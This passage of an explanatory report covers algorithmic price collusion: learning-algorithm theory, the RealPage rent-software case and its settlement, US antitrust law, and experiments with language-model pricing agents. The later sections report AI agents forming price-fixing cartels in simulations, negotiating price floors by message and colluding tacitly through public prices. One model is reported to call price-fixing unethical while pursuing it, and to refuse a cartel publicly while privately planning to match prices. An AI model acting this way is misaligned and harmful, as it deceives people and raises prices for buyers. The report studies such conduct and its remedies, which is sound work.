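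The optimiser can do better with different odds. The researchers calculated numerically that, with the optimiser's best fixed policy, each seller earns about 1/e, or 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. When prices can take any value, the optimiser can produce these figures by setting the chance that its price is at least p to 1/(ep), for every p from 1/e to 1. A learner that charges any price p in that range then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then sells only in the 37% of rounds when the optimiser charges the full 1, and the optimiser makes the other sales at lower prices.

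If the optimiser always charged slightly less than the learner, it would take the whole market for a while. But the learner would lower its price once it stopped making sales, and the optimiser would end up with less profit. The learner's ordinary search for profit therefore deters undercutting as a threat would, even though the learner has no rule for retaliating.

A somewhat stricter standard, called no swap regret, also requires that the learner could not have earned more in hindsight by replacing one price with another throughout, such as charging 0.6 every time it charged 0.7. If the learner's algorithm meets this standard, the two programs are very nearly in equilibrium, meaning that neither owner could gain noticeably by switching to any other program.

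Yet prices end up competitive when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, or when both use certain other common no-regret methods. Whether a program raises prices for buyers can therefore depend on which algorithm its rival uses. The model has only two sellers, and the buyer accepts any price below 1, so the 0.74 figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market.

Newer work suggests that even simpler algorithms can keep prices high. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each seller ignores its rival's price, uses its own sales to estimate how customers respond to its price, and sets the price that looks most profitable under that estimate. If the two prices happen to rise together, each seller loses few customers, concludes that its customers don't care much about price and raises it again. Two other recent papers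 found that prices rise this way only if something links the sellers, such as experiments that happen to coincide or a habit of copying each other's prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* shows that the link can develop by itself, even if the sellers experiment independently. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) also studies sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, and notes that several earlier papers made the same assumption without discussing it.

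### What should count as collusion?

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition from Harrington, because sellers who price too high by mistake should eventually notice and correct it. Other researchers use "algorithmic collusion" more loosely. The 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* applies it to learning programs whose prices end up above the competitive price.

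The fixed policy and the learning algorithm fall between these definitions. Prices are close to monopoly level and neither seller is making a mistake, but neither program contains a threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may have to include such pairs. Anyone expanding it would then have to decide which owner did something wrong, when one used a respectable learning algorithm and the other chose its prices without looking at its rival's.

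Each definition implies a different test for regulators. Clark and Ershov suggest running programs through simulated markets before companies use them and flagging any that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. This test could catch programs like those in the 2020 experiment, but the fixed policy would pass because it doesn't respond to anything.

Hartline, Long and Zhang, and separately Chassang and Ortner, propose checking each seller for swap regret instead. If both sellers in a two-seller market pass, average prices must be competitive. The fixed policy would fail this test, since in hindsight its owner would have earned far more by always charging slightly less than the learner did. But the owner could fairly reply that the learner would have cut its price too. A regulator that enforced the test would require sellers to ignore how their rivals will react, a much broader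 demand than a ban on making deals.

To apply the test, an auditor also needs to know what the product costs to make. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which high prices passed the test because they looked like competitive prices for a seller with higher costs. In the earlier market example, 70 is a cartel price if each unit costs 40 to make, but an auditor who believed the cost was 70 would think the price was competitive.

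According to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), there is still no consensus on whether existing US competition law covers programs that learn on their own to keep prices high. Courts have more to examine when competing sellers buy their pricing program from the same company and supply it with their data.

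## Rival landlords using one pricing program

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. Landlords competing for the same tenants gave the company private lease records, which its software used to advise all of them. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. RealPage and five of the landlords have since settled with the department, and no court has ruled on whether the arrangement was illegal.

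### How the software recommended a rent

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the RealPage settlement, describes three products. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, took data from the software that landlords use to run their buildings. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and current and projected occupancy. The third, Lease Rent Options, used figures that landlords entered themselves, which sometimes included private ones. RealPage and the landlords also phoned and emailed staff at competing buildings to ask for information.

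Anyone can look up an advertised rent, but a signed lease shows what the tenant actually paid after any private discount. AI Revenue Management used such records as follows:

1. Models trained on many landlords' records estimated how likely people were to apply for an apartment in a particular building, and how likely its tenants were to renew.
2. When a landlord ran the program, it combined these estimates with data from that building and from competing ones.
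3. It recommended a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments, and calculated prices for individual apartments.
4. The landlord accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation. An "auto-accept" feature could approve any recommendation that fell within set limits.

RealPage also employed pricing advisors who helped landlords choose their settings. Pinnacle, one of the largest apartment managers in the country, reviewed the recommendations every day, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on its own settlement.

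The department alleged that the program's built-in rules, called guardrails, pushed its rent recommendations up. The program calculated a range from competitors' rents. It never recommended a rent below the range, but it could recommend one above it. Suppose the range is $1,500 to $2,000, and a building's supply and demand point to $1,400 half the time and $2,100 the other half. Without guardrails, the recommendations would average $1,750. With them, the program would recommend $1,500 instead of $1,400, raising the average to $1,800. If the competitors use the same program, their rents have a floor too, which helps keep the bottom of everyone's range from falling.

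### Why one program can coordinate rivals

Landlords could end up charging a cartel's price by following the same program. In an invented example, two landlords each own 100 apartments. If only one landlord raises its rent by $100, it loses eight tenants, four of them to the other landlord. If both raise their rents by $100, each loses only four.

| | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
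| **Both charge $1,000** | 80 each | $80,000 each |
| **Both charge $1,500** | 60 each | $90,000 each |
| **One charges $1,125 while the other charges $1,500** | 90 and 45 | $101,250 and $67,500 |

The competitive price here is $1,000. Suppose a program advises both landlords and was trained on data from years in which their rents rose and fell together. In that data, each landlord lost four tenants for every $100 increase in rent, not eight, so the program recommends $1,500 to both, the same rent they would choose as a cartel. This can happen without anyone instructing the program to collude and without the landlords speaking to each other.

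Each landlord would still earn more by rejecting the advice and charging $1,125, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator in the earlier market example removed that temptation by setting both prices itself, whereas RealPage's customers could always reject the recommended rents. But a landlord that knows its rivals use the same program can expect them to charge similar rents, and auto-accept makes following the advice the easiest choice. Private data also discourage cheating, because a cartel member usually cheats through secret discounts to avoid provoking its rivals, and a program that uses signed leases can respond to them.

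The US Justice Department alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organised for users. It also alleged that both RealPage and landlords described the software's effect as a rising tide that lifts all ships.

The program also has to cover enough of the market, because otherwise tenants can move to landlords that don't use it. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported.

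### What happened to rents

RealPage argues that its software helped tenants. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said that the private data included rents that were typically lower than advertised ones, and that using this data had reduced rents and vacancies. This is plausible if landlords would otherwise have copied one another's advertised rents. Software that predicts demand well should also lead landlords with empty apartments to cut rents sooner.

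Occupancy can help distinguish better forecasting from coordination. Better forecasting should make rents rise and fall with demand and fill more apartments, whereas coordination should raise rents and leave more apartments empty, as in the example, where occupancy falls from 80% to 60%.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) looked for both effects in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They compared US apartment buildings that adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019 with other buildings in the same markets. Buildings with the software raised rents more when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, which supports RealPage's account. But in markets where more buildings used software, rents were higher and occupancy was lower.

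The researchers then estimated how tenants choose between buildings and compared models of landlords' behaviour. A model in which users of the same software set rents jointly explained actual rents better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit. The researchers put the cost of coordination at about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost, averaging $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used such software and totalling $3.8 billion for 2023. The estimate comes from a model of what coordinated pricing would cost, so it is not separate evidence that landlords coordinated.

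Calder-Wang and Kim provide the better evidence, but landlords chose whether to adopt the software, and they may have been more eager to do so where rents were about to rise. Their test of joint pricing is also reliable only if they estimated tenants' choices correctly. The software may both help each landlord follow demand better, as RealPage claims, and weaken competition between landlords, as is alleged.

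### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department claimed that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software designed to align rents. It also accused RealPage of using its store of data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Newsday reported. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets these limits:

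| | What RealPage may do |
|---|---|
| **Recommending a rent** | Use the landlord's own private data and public data, but generally not other landlords' private data |
| **Training its models** | Use other landlords' private data only if they are at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in effect |
| **Training on rents** | Use other landlords' private rents only to train the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer |
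| **Local detail** | Let its three existing models distinguish between states, but not smaller areas; train any others on such data only at national level |
| **Price range** | Set a floor only if landlords can let recommendations fall below it as far as they can rise above the ceiling |
| **Daily changes** | Limit increases and decreases only by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses |
| **Auto-accept** | Offer it only if each landlord sets its own limits |
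| **Full buildings** | Raise the recommended rent when a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, but only on the basis of that building's own data |
| **User meetings** | Discuss how the software works, but not pricing strategies or trends based on private data |

RealPage also must not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations, make those recommendations harder to reject, or lower the target number of leases to justify a higher rent.

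As a narrow exception, if a landlord's building has less than two years of records and the landlord owns no comparable building, RealPage can borrow data from a comparable building in a different metropolitan area, but it cannot use the same borrowed data for two competing owners. The limits last seven years, although the government can end them after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and can inspect the software's code.

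The settlement still lets RealPage's software use public data, including advertised rents, publicly offered discounts, vacancies, and anything a landlord tells someone who plausibly presents themselves as a prospective tenant. The program mainly loses access to recent signed rents and private discounts. This could still matter a good deal, because landlords can again undercut their rivals without the program taking it into account. Keppo and colleagues think their own experiments support the government's focus on data sharing, although they restricted only one seller's data, while the settlement restricts everyone's.

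Critics wanted more from the settlement. Common Dreams quoted Hepner, who called it a sham and argued, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The American Antitrust Institute submitted a critical commentary, *Closing Costs* (2026). The government considered eight public comments and kept the settlement's terms (Department of Justice, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). A federal judge approved them that month (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

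The landlords' settlements differ in ways that could affect competition. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) prohibits Willow Bridge, a large property manager, from agreeing with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. It also prohibits most software trained on other landlords' private data, but allows any product that meets RealPage's looser terms. It states that selling information by subscription does not in itself make that information private, which could allow companies to collect and sell rental data.

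Pinnacle settled in September 2026, when the government still had claims against other defendants. Several states are also continuing their own cases. They have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves them nothing to pursue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

In October 2026 another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' class action against RealPage and about 50 landlords, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time from October 2018 to November 2025. The total is less than a tenth of the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate of tenants' losses in 2023 alone, but settlements also reflect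 the risk of losing at trial, which was considerable in this case.

### The need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but it does not forbid high prices. If one landlord sees that another charges $1,500 and independently decides to charge the same, neither has broken the law. Section 2 covers monopolies, but it rarely applies to competing landlords when none of them dominates the market.

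When landlords share a pricing program, prosecutors can base a case on each landlord's contract with the company that supplies it, but they still have to show that these contracts restrain competition between the landlords. The government based its case against Pinnacle on claims that the landlords supplied private data that influenced one another's rents, and that they understood that using the software would probably align their pricing.

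Courts have found agreements between companies that never met. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and demanding minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each knew that the plan needed the others to take part and went along with it. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The cinema chain was the hub, its dealings with each distributor were the spokes, and the understanding among the distributors was the rim, without which there would have been only separate contracts.

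*Gibson v. Cendyn* is one such case that failed. Hotel guests argued that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had inflated room rates by licensing pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. A trial court dismissed the case, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and argued only that the licences themselves restrained trade. The judges disagreed because each hotel remained free to ignore the software's recommendations and set its own rates.

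The guests in the appeal also did not base their case on the pooling of the hotels' private data, which was central to the RealPage case, so the ruling does not establish that RealPage's original software was lawful. But it does suggest that the version allowed by the settlement would be hard to challenge under federal law in the western states, because that version relies mainly on public data and landlords can reject its advice.

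### New state laws and federal guidance

Fortune reported that the governors of California and New York signed laws on pricing software in October 2025, and that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed their own restrictions.

California's AB 325 applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was arguably illegal already. It also forbids users and distributors from coercing anyone else into adopting the recommended price, even without a conspiracy.

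The law's biggest effect may be procedural, because a complaint under California's competition law no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage where companies have to hand over internal documents, which often contain the evidence of an agreement. But hotel guests who sued over software like Cendyn's would still eventually have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

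New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents or vacancies from two or more landlords, processing it, and recommending rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations breaks the law, so a tenant doesn't need to prove that the landlords had an agreement. The definition covers both public and private data. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the right to free speech by restricting advice based on public information.

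Neither law has been in force for a full year, and most leases last 12 months, so it is too early to judge their effect on rents.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), which asked a panel of former enforcement officials what the new guidelines should cover. Several wanted the agencies to explain how they view pricing software that uses private data from several rivals. Others wanted the agencies to restore "safe harbours", conditions under which companies can share information without fear of prosecution.

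One panellist recommended reviving a 1996 statement on health care. It generally protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than a quarter of any figure. RealPage was a third party that combined data from many landlords, but it used current data. The settlement's 12-month limit is much stricter than the statement's three months. New guidelines could clarify how old or how aggregated shared data must be, but they would not bind the courts, and companies that share nothing would have little reason to consult them.

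### When separate programs watch public prices

Most of the rules above would not apply to separate programs that keep prices high just by watching one another's prices, as the programs in the simulations did.

| | Shared program using rivals' private data | Shared program using public data | Separate programs using public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sherman Act, section 1** | Illegal if the arrangement restrains competition | Illegal only with proof of an agreement that restrains competition | Illegal only with proof of an agreement that restrains competition |
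| **RealPage settlement** | Forbidden to RealPage, with exceptions | Allowed | Does not apply |
| **California's AB 325** | Illegal with conspiracy or coercion | Illegal with conspiracy or coercion | Does not apply |
| **New York's law** | Illegal for rents | Probably illegal for rents | Unclear |

New York's definition might cover a landlord's own program if it gathers rent prices from several rivals' websites and recommends a rent. But a court could decide that a program advising only one landlord does not coordinate anything.

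The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, so it could in theory act against landlords who use separate programs. It tried something similar against makers of a petrol additive whose independent practices seemed to keep prices high. A federal appeals court overturned its order in *Ethyl* (1984) because the FTC had shown neither an agreement nor signs of oppressive conduct, such as anticompetitive intent. Lawmakers would probably need to write a new rule to cover separate programs reliably.

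Supporters of such a rule can point out that buyers pay the same high price whether or not sellers have agreed on it. Posner, a legal scholar, argued in 1969 that courts should treat sellers who knowingly keep prices high together as having agreed. Turner, another legal scholar, had made the classic objection in 1962 that a court cannot sensibly order a company to ignore its rivals when setting prices, because any competent manager will take them into account.

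Turner's objection is weaker when software sets prices, because a court can order a company to remove rivals' prices from the program's inputs, and an inspector can check the code. Harrington, an economist, has proposed making certain kinds of pricing program illegal whether or not their owners have agreed on anything. Companies would then know in advance which programs were banned. This is fairer than punishing them because a judge later decides that their prices were too high.

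But a ban on using rivals' prices could hurt buyers. When one shop cuts its price, others often cut theirs to keep their customers, and a program that could not use rivals' prices would respond more slowly or not at all. The ban would also miss some programs that raise prices, including the fixed policy described earlier and those that use only their own sales figures. An employee could also get around the ban by looking up rivals' prices and adjusting the program's settings by hand.

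Regulators could limit how quickly programs respond instead of what data they can access. In the apartment example, a landlord that undercuts at $1,125 earns an extra $11,250 a month until its rival reacts. If the rival's program matches the cut within a day, the gain is only about $375. If the program has to wait a month, the landlord earns the full $11,250, which makes undercutting more tempting. Governments have already regulated when prices can change without having to prove an agreement. In 2011, for example, Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon.

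A delay may also force a seller whose costs suddenly rise to sell at a loss until it can raise its price. It would do little where sellers are patient enough to forgo a month's extra profit. Limits on response times therefore make most sense in markets where a few sellers can change their prices many times a day, such as petrol. They matter less for apartments, where a tenant who signs a lease usually keeps the same rent for a year. Regulators can do more there by restricting the programs that rival landlords share.

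## Language-model sellers: when they fix prices and when they do not

A shop can describe its business to a language model in a few paragraphs and ask for a price the same day. It needs neither the hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice that Q-learning programs need before they can keep prices high, nor the shared supplier that landlords who used RealPage relied on. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the first experiments on what happens when competing shops set prices this way.

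### One sentence in the instructions

Fish and colleagues reused the two-seller market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning, but a GPT-4 agent set each seller's price. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. According to Garra, who later repeated the experiment, each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It did not know how customers responded to prices and could not send messages. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

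Both versions of the instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the other that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. In 21 runs of each, prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the sentence about profitability, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. Neither version told the agents to cooperate or to punish a rival.

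Garra found the same effect of wording with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but lower prices overall. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the sentence about profitability and in 29% with the sentence about selling more.

In the original experiment, the agents' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a passage about avoiding a price war, and restarted the market from that point. Prices rose as a result. The result is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices.

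The researchers also estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round:

price = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price.

With the sentence about profitability, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. If a rival cut its price by 0.10 and kept it there, the agent would therefore lower its own price by about 0.01 in the next round and about 0.02 in the long run (0.10 × 0.103 / (1 − 0.484)).

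That is a mild punishment. Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and one permanently drops its price to 1.70. The seller that cut its price would still see its profit rise from about 33.7 to 39.3 per round after its rival reacted this much. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war, even though the usual response to a cut was much milder. But these estimates come mostly from small, routine price changes, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large cut.

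### With and without messages

In the same study as the fight over a server, Anthropic tested the effect of a private channel by putting between three and eight agents in a pricing game. All the agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Their messages were not binding, but the agents could use them to settle on one of many possible high prices.

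Anthropic then removed all direct communication, so the agents could no longer make the kind of explicit agreement that competition law forbids. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public listings board. Equal prices do not prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs and the same product would also charge equal prices, close to 10, if they competed hard. Anthropic calls the result collusion but gives no price levels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can coordinate through public prices, but weaker evidence of how much buyers would lose.

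Agents have also used messages to fix prices in auctions. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on an online forum, describes eight-round auctions in which participants could message one another. Every model tested used the messages to negotiate and enforce price floors, although its instructions did not suggest this.

### What makes a high price hold

Keppo and colleagues changed the conditions that, in theory, let sellers detect and punish a price cut. They used the same market as Fish and colleagues, with sellers running on a fairly small open model from DeepSeek. They instructed each seller to be either patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, or short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0. They ran each market 10 times for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

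| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 | Rise above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two short-sighted** | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| **Two patient** | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| **Two patient, one unable to see the other's prices** | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| **Three patient** | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| **Four patient** | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
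| **Five patient** | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues measured every price rise from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, at about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column of the table corrects for this.

The threat of punishment kept two patient sellers at a high price, but it did not work on a short-sighted seller, which placed no value on later rounds. In a typical run when the two types were paired, the patient seller settled at about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60.

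Prices did not fall all the way to 1.47, because a seller whose rival charges a high price can charge more without losing many customers. Against a rival at 1.65, the most profitable price in a single round is about 1.55. Most of the short-sighted seller's increase can therefore be explained without cooperation.

Missing data weakens punishment in a different way. Suppose one seller notices a price cut by the other with probability ρ. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, the other seller will keep to the high price only if its discount factor δ satisfies

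δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)],

where D is its profit from undercutting, C its profit when both charge the high price, and N its profit when they compete. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold is one half if the seller always notices a cut and four fifths if it notices one cut in four. If it never notices, no amount of patience is enough.

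The agents behaved much as this suggests. In a typical run, the seller without data on its rival stayed at 1.60. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, but its rival did not respond. It then tested 1.55 and stayed there because the rival still did not react. This was close to 1.53, the most profitable price against a rival that never moves from 1.60.

As in the earlier market with identical products, extra sellers make undercutting more tempting. When all sellers in this market charge the monopoly price, the most profitable undercut raises a seller's profit for that round by about 22% with two sellers and about 77% with four. Punishment also becomes less precise, since a price cut aimed at one offender hurts every other seller too.

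Three sellers kept prices higher than two sellers did. They settled at 2.00, the exact monopoly price for three sellers. Because 2.00 is also a round number, the agents may have found it easier to settle on the same price without messages. Four sellers took more than twice as long to reach similar prices, and five never did so within 1,000 rounds. In their written reasoning, they turned to the risk that others would undercut them.

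However, five sellers still charged well above the competitive level. Measured against the right baseline, the 3% in the original results becomes 15%, and even that figure uses the lowest of the five final prices in each run. Adding sellers helped buyers in these experiments, but less than the headline figures suggest.

The results also depend on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, using five runs for each condition. Two patient sellers raised prices by 57%. The rise was 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. These differences lowered prices, as before, but the average price in all three conditions was still above 1.92, the price at which two sellers would earn the most together. A difference of this kind had almost restored competition between DeepSeek agents.

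### Does it help if the sellers use different models?

In the experiments so far, the sellers used copies of one model, but real competitors may choose different suppliers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two copies of the larger model. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. The experiment showed little sign of the extra difficulty one might expect different models to have in predicting one another.

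Lee (2026) tested this more fully in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Each market had four sellers, who exchanged no messages, and lasted 200 rounds. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four suppliers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each and measured the last 50 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

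In the table, the sellers' gain is the profit gain that Calvano and colleagues used, where 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel. For buyers, 100% is what they would gain under competition and 0% is what they would gain under a monopoly.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
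| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 33% | 69% |
| **Two Gemini, two GPT** | 2.06 | 35% | 15% |
| **Two Claude, two GPT** | 1.55 | −4% | 85% |
| **Two GPT, two DeepSeek** | 1.55 | −11% | 91% |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

Low profits sometimes came from prices that were too high rather than from competition. The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative arrangement. Buyers in both kinds of market were worse off than they would have been with a well-run cartel.

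Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. On average, sellers achieved 31% of the possible gain in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together kept profits higher than either did alone. Only the mixture of all four models showed a statistically significant reduction, and that result becomes borderline after correcting for the number of mixtures Lee tested.

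The agents' opening prices help explain the pattern. Every Gemini agent began at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. All the models adjusted their prices in the first 30 rounds, but Gemini and Claude then almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with two Gemini sellers started high and usually settled at a high price, while DeepSeek's early undercutting led Claude to lower its prices before it stopped adjusting. GPT agents kept changing their prices throughout, and two of them were enough to prevent most markets from settling.

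Punishment seems to have played a small part once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini agents that a rival had just undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek. A rival could therefore usually stay slightly cheaper without provoking an immediate price cut.

DeepSeek undercut Gemini when the two shared a market, charging 1.79 on average while Gemini charged 1.85. This difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that could keep them high.

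This makes it harder to decide which seller's owner should be liable, because the seller that led prices up gained relatively little, and the seller that profited most had undercut the others.

*Institutional AI* also casts doubt on the idea that using models from different suppliers is enough to prevent collusion. It used a market in which two sellers chose how much of two products to make, and scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the sellers had divided the products between them. Average scores were 2.8 to 3.2 for pairs of the same model and 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of different models.

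The way an owner sets up an agent may matter more than who supplied the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every round after reading their own and their rival's full price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received only a summary of their own results every 25 rounds, then set the odds of software picking each price until the next summary. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards the competitive price.

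Bichler and colleagues suggest that the summaries turned pricing into a simple search for profit. If a high price failed to sell, the agent became less likely to choose it again. An agent that could see its rival's whole price history could instead treat a high price as an invitation to its rival and wait for a response.

When one agent had the full history and the other could not see its rival's prices, the better-informed agent sometimes kept its price high while the other sold just below it. The better-informed agent also occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers. Both prices could stay above cost, even though the agents had different information and never settled at a fixed price.

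These experiments suggest that replacing one language model with another often changes who profits but does not reliably protect buyers. Variety helps buyers more when it adds a seller that does not raise its prices when the others do. The Q-learning program that Keppo and colleagues paired with a language model had this effect, as did the seller that could not see its rival's prices. A market with several brands of model may not include such a seller.

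### Cartels in a vending-machine contest

In most pricing experiments, an agent only chooses a price or quantity. In Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by the company Andon Labs, language models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year in the same location. They negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, they can also email one another, trade and transfer money, and are scored only on their final bank balance.

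Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in this contest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later Claude model still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors.

The next model reversed that improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

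According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it as "market stabilization". In another case, it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An agent that has learned only to avoid explicit agreements may therefore switch to tacit collusion.

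Claude Opus 5 was less reliable at keeping agreements with other sellers, breaking 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT model and one for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechRepublic reported that Claude recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and dividing products among the sellers.

Opus 5 broke truces but did not win the July 2026 contest that TechFeed describes. It finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A broken truce can lower prices for customers, so the number of cartels that agents form is a poor measure of harm unless we also know how long each one lasted and how far it raised prices.

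The contest also rewards only money, much as agents in the laboratory experiments were told to maximise profit. It is a reasonable test of how an agent behaves when its owner sets a hard financial target and leaves it alone. It is weaker evidence about agents whose owners review important decisions or give them a reason to obey competition law.

### Which remedies work

Researchers have tested several ways to stop language-model sellers from colluding. The table shows results from Keppo and colleagues, Garra, *Institutional AI* and Lee. The studies measured different things, so each row is best read on its own.

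| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction to avoid collusion** | Price above the competitive level | 57% | −29% |
| **Written ban on collusion** | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% |
| **Warning that somebody is monitoring the market** | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices | 57% | 24% |
| **Penalty deducted from profits** | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices | 57% | 8% |
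| **Public rules with fines** | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 6% |
| **An extra seller with random prices** | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices | 57% | −37% |
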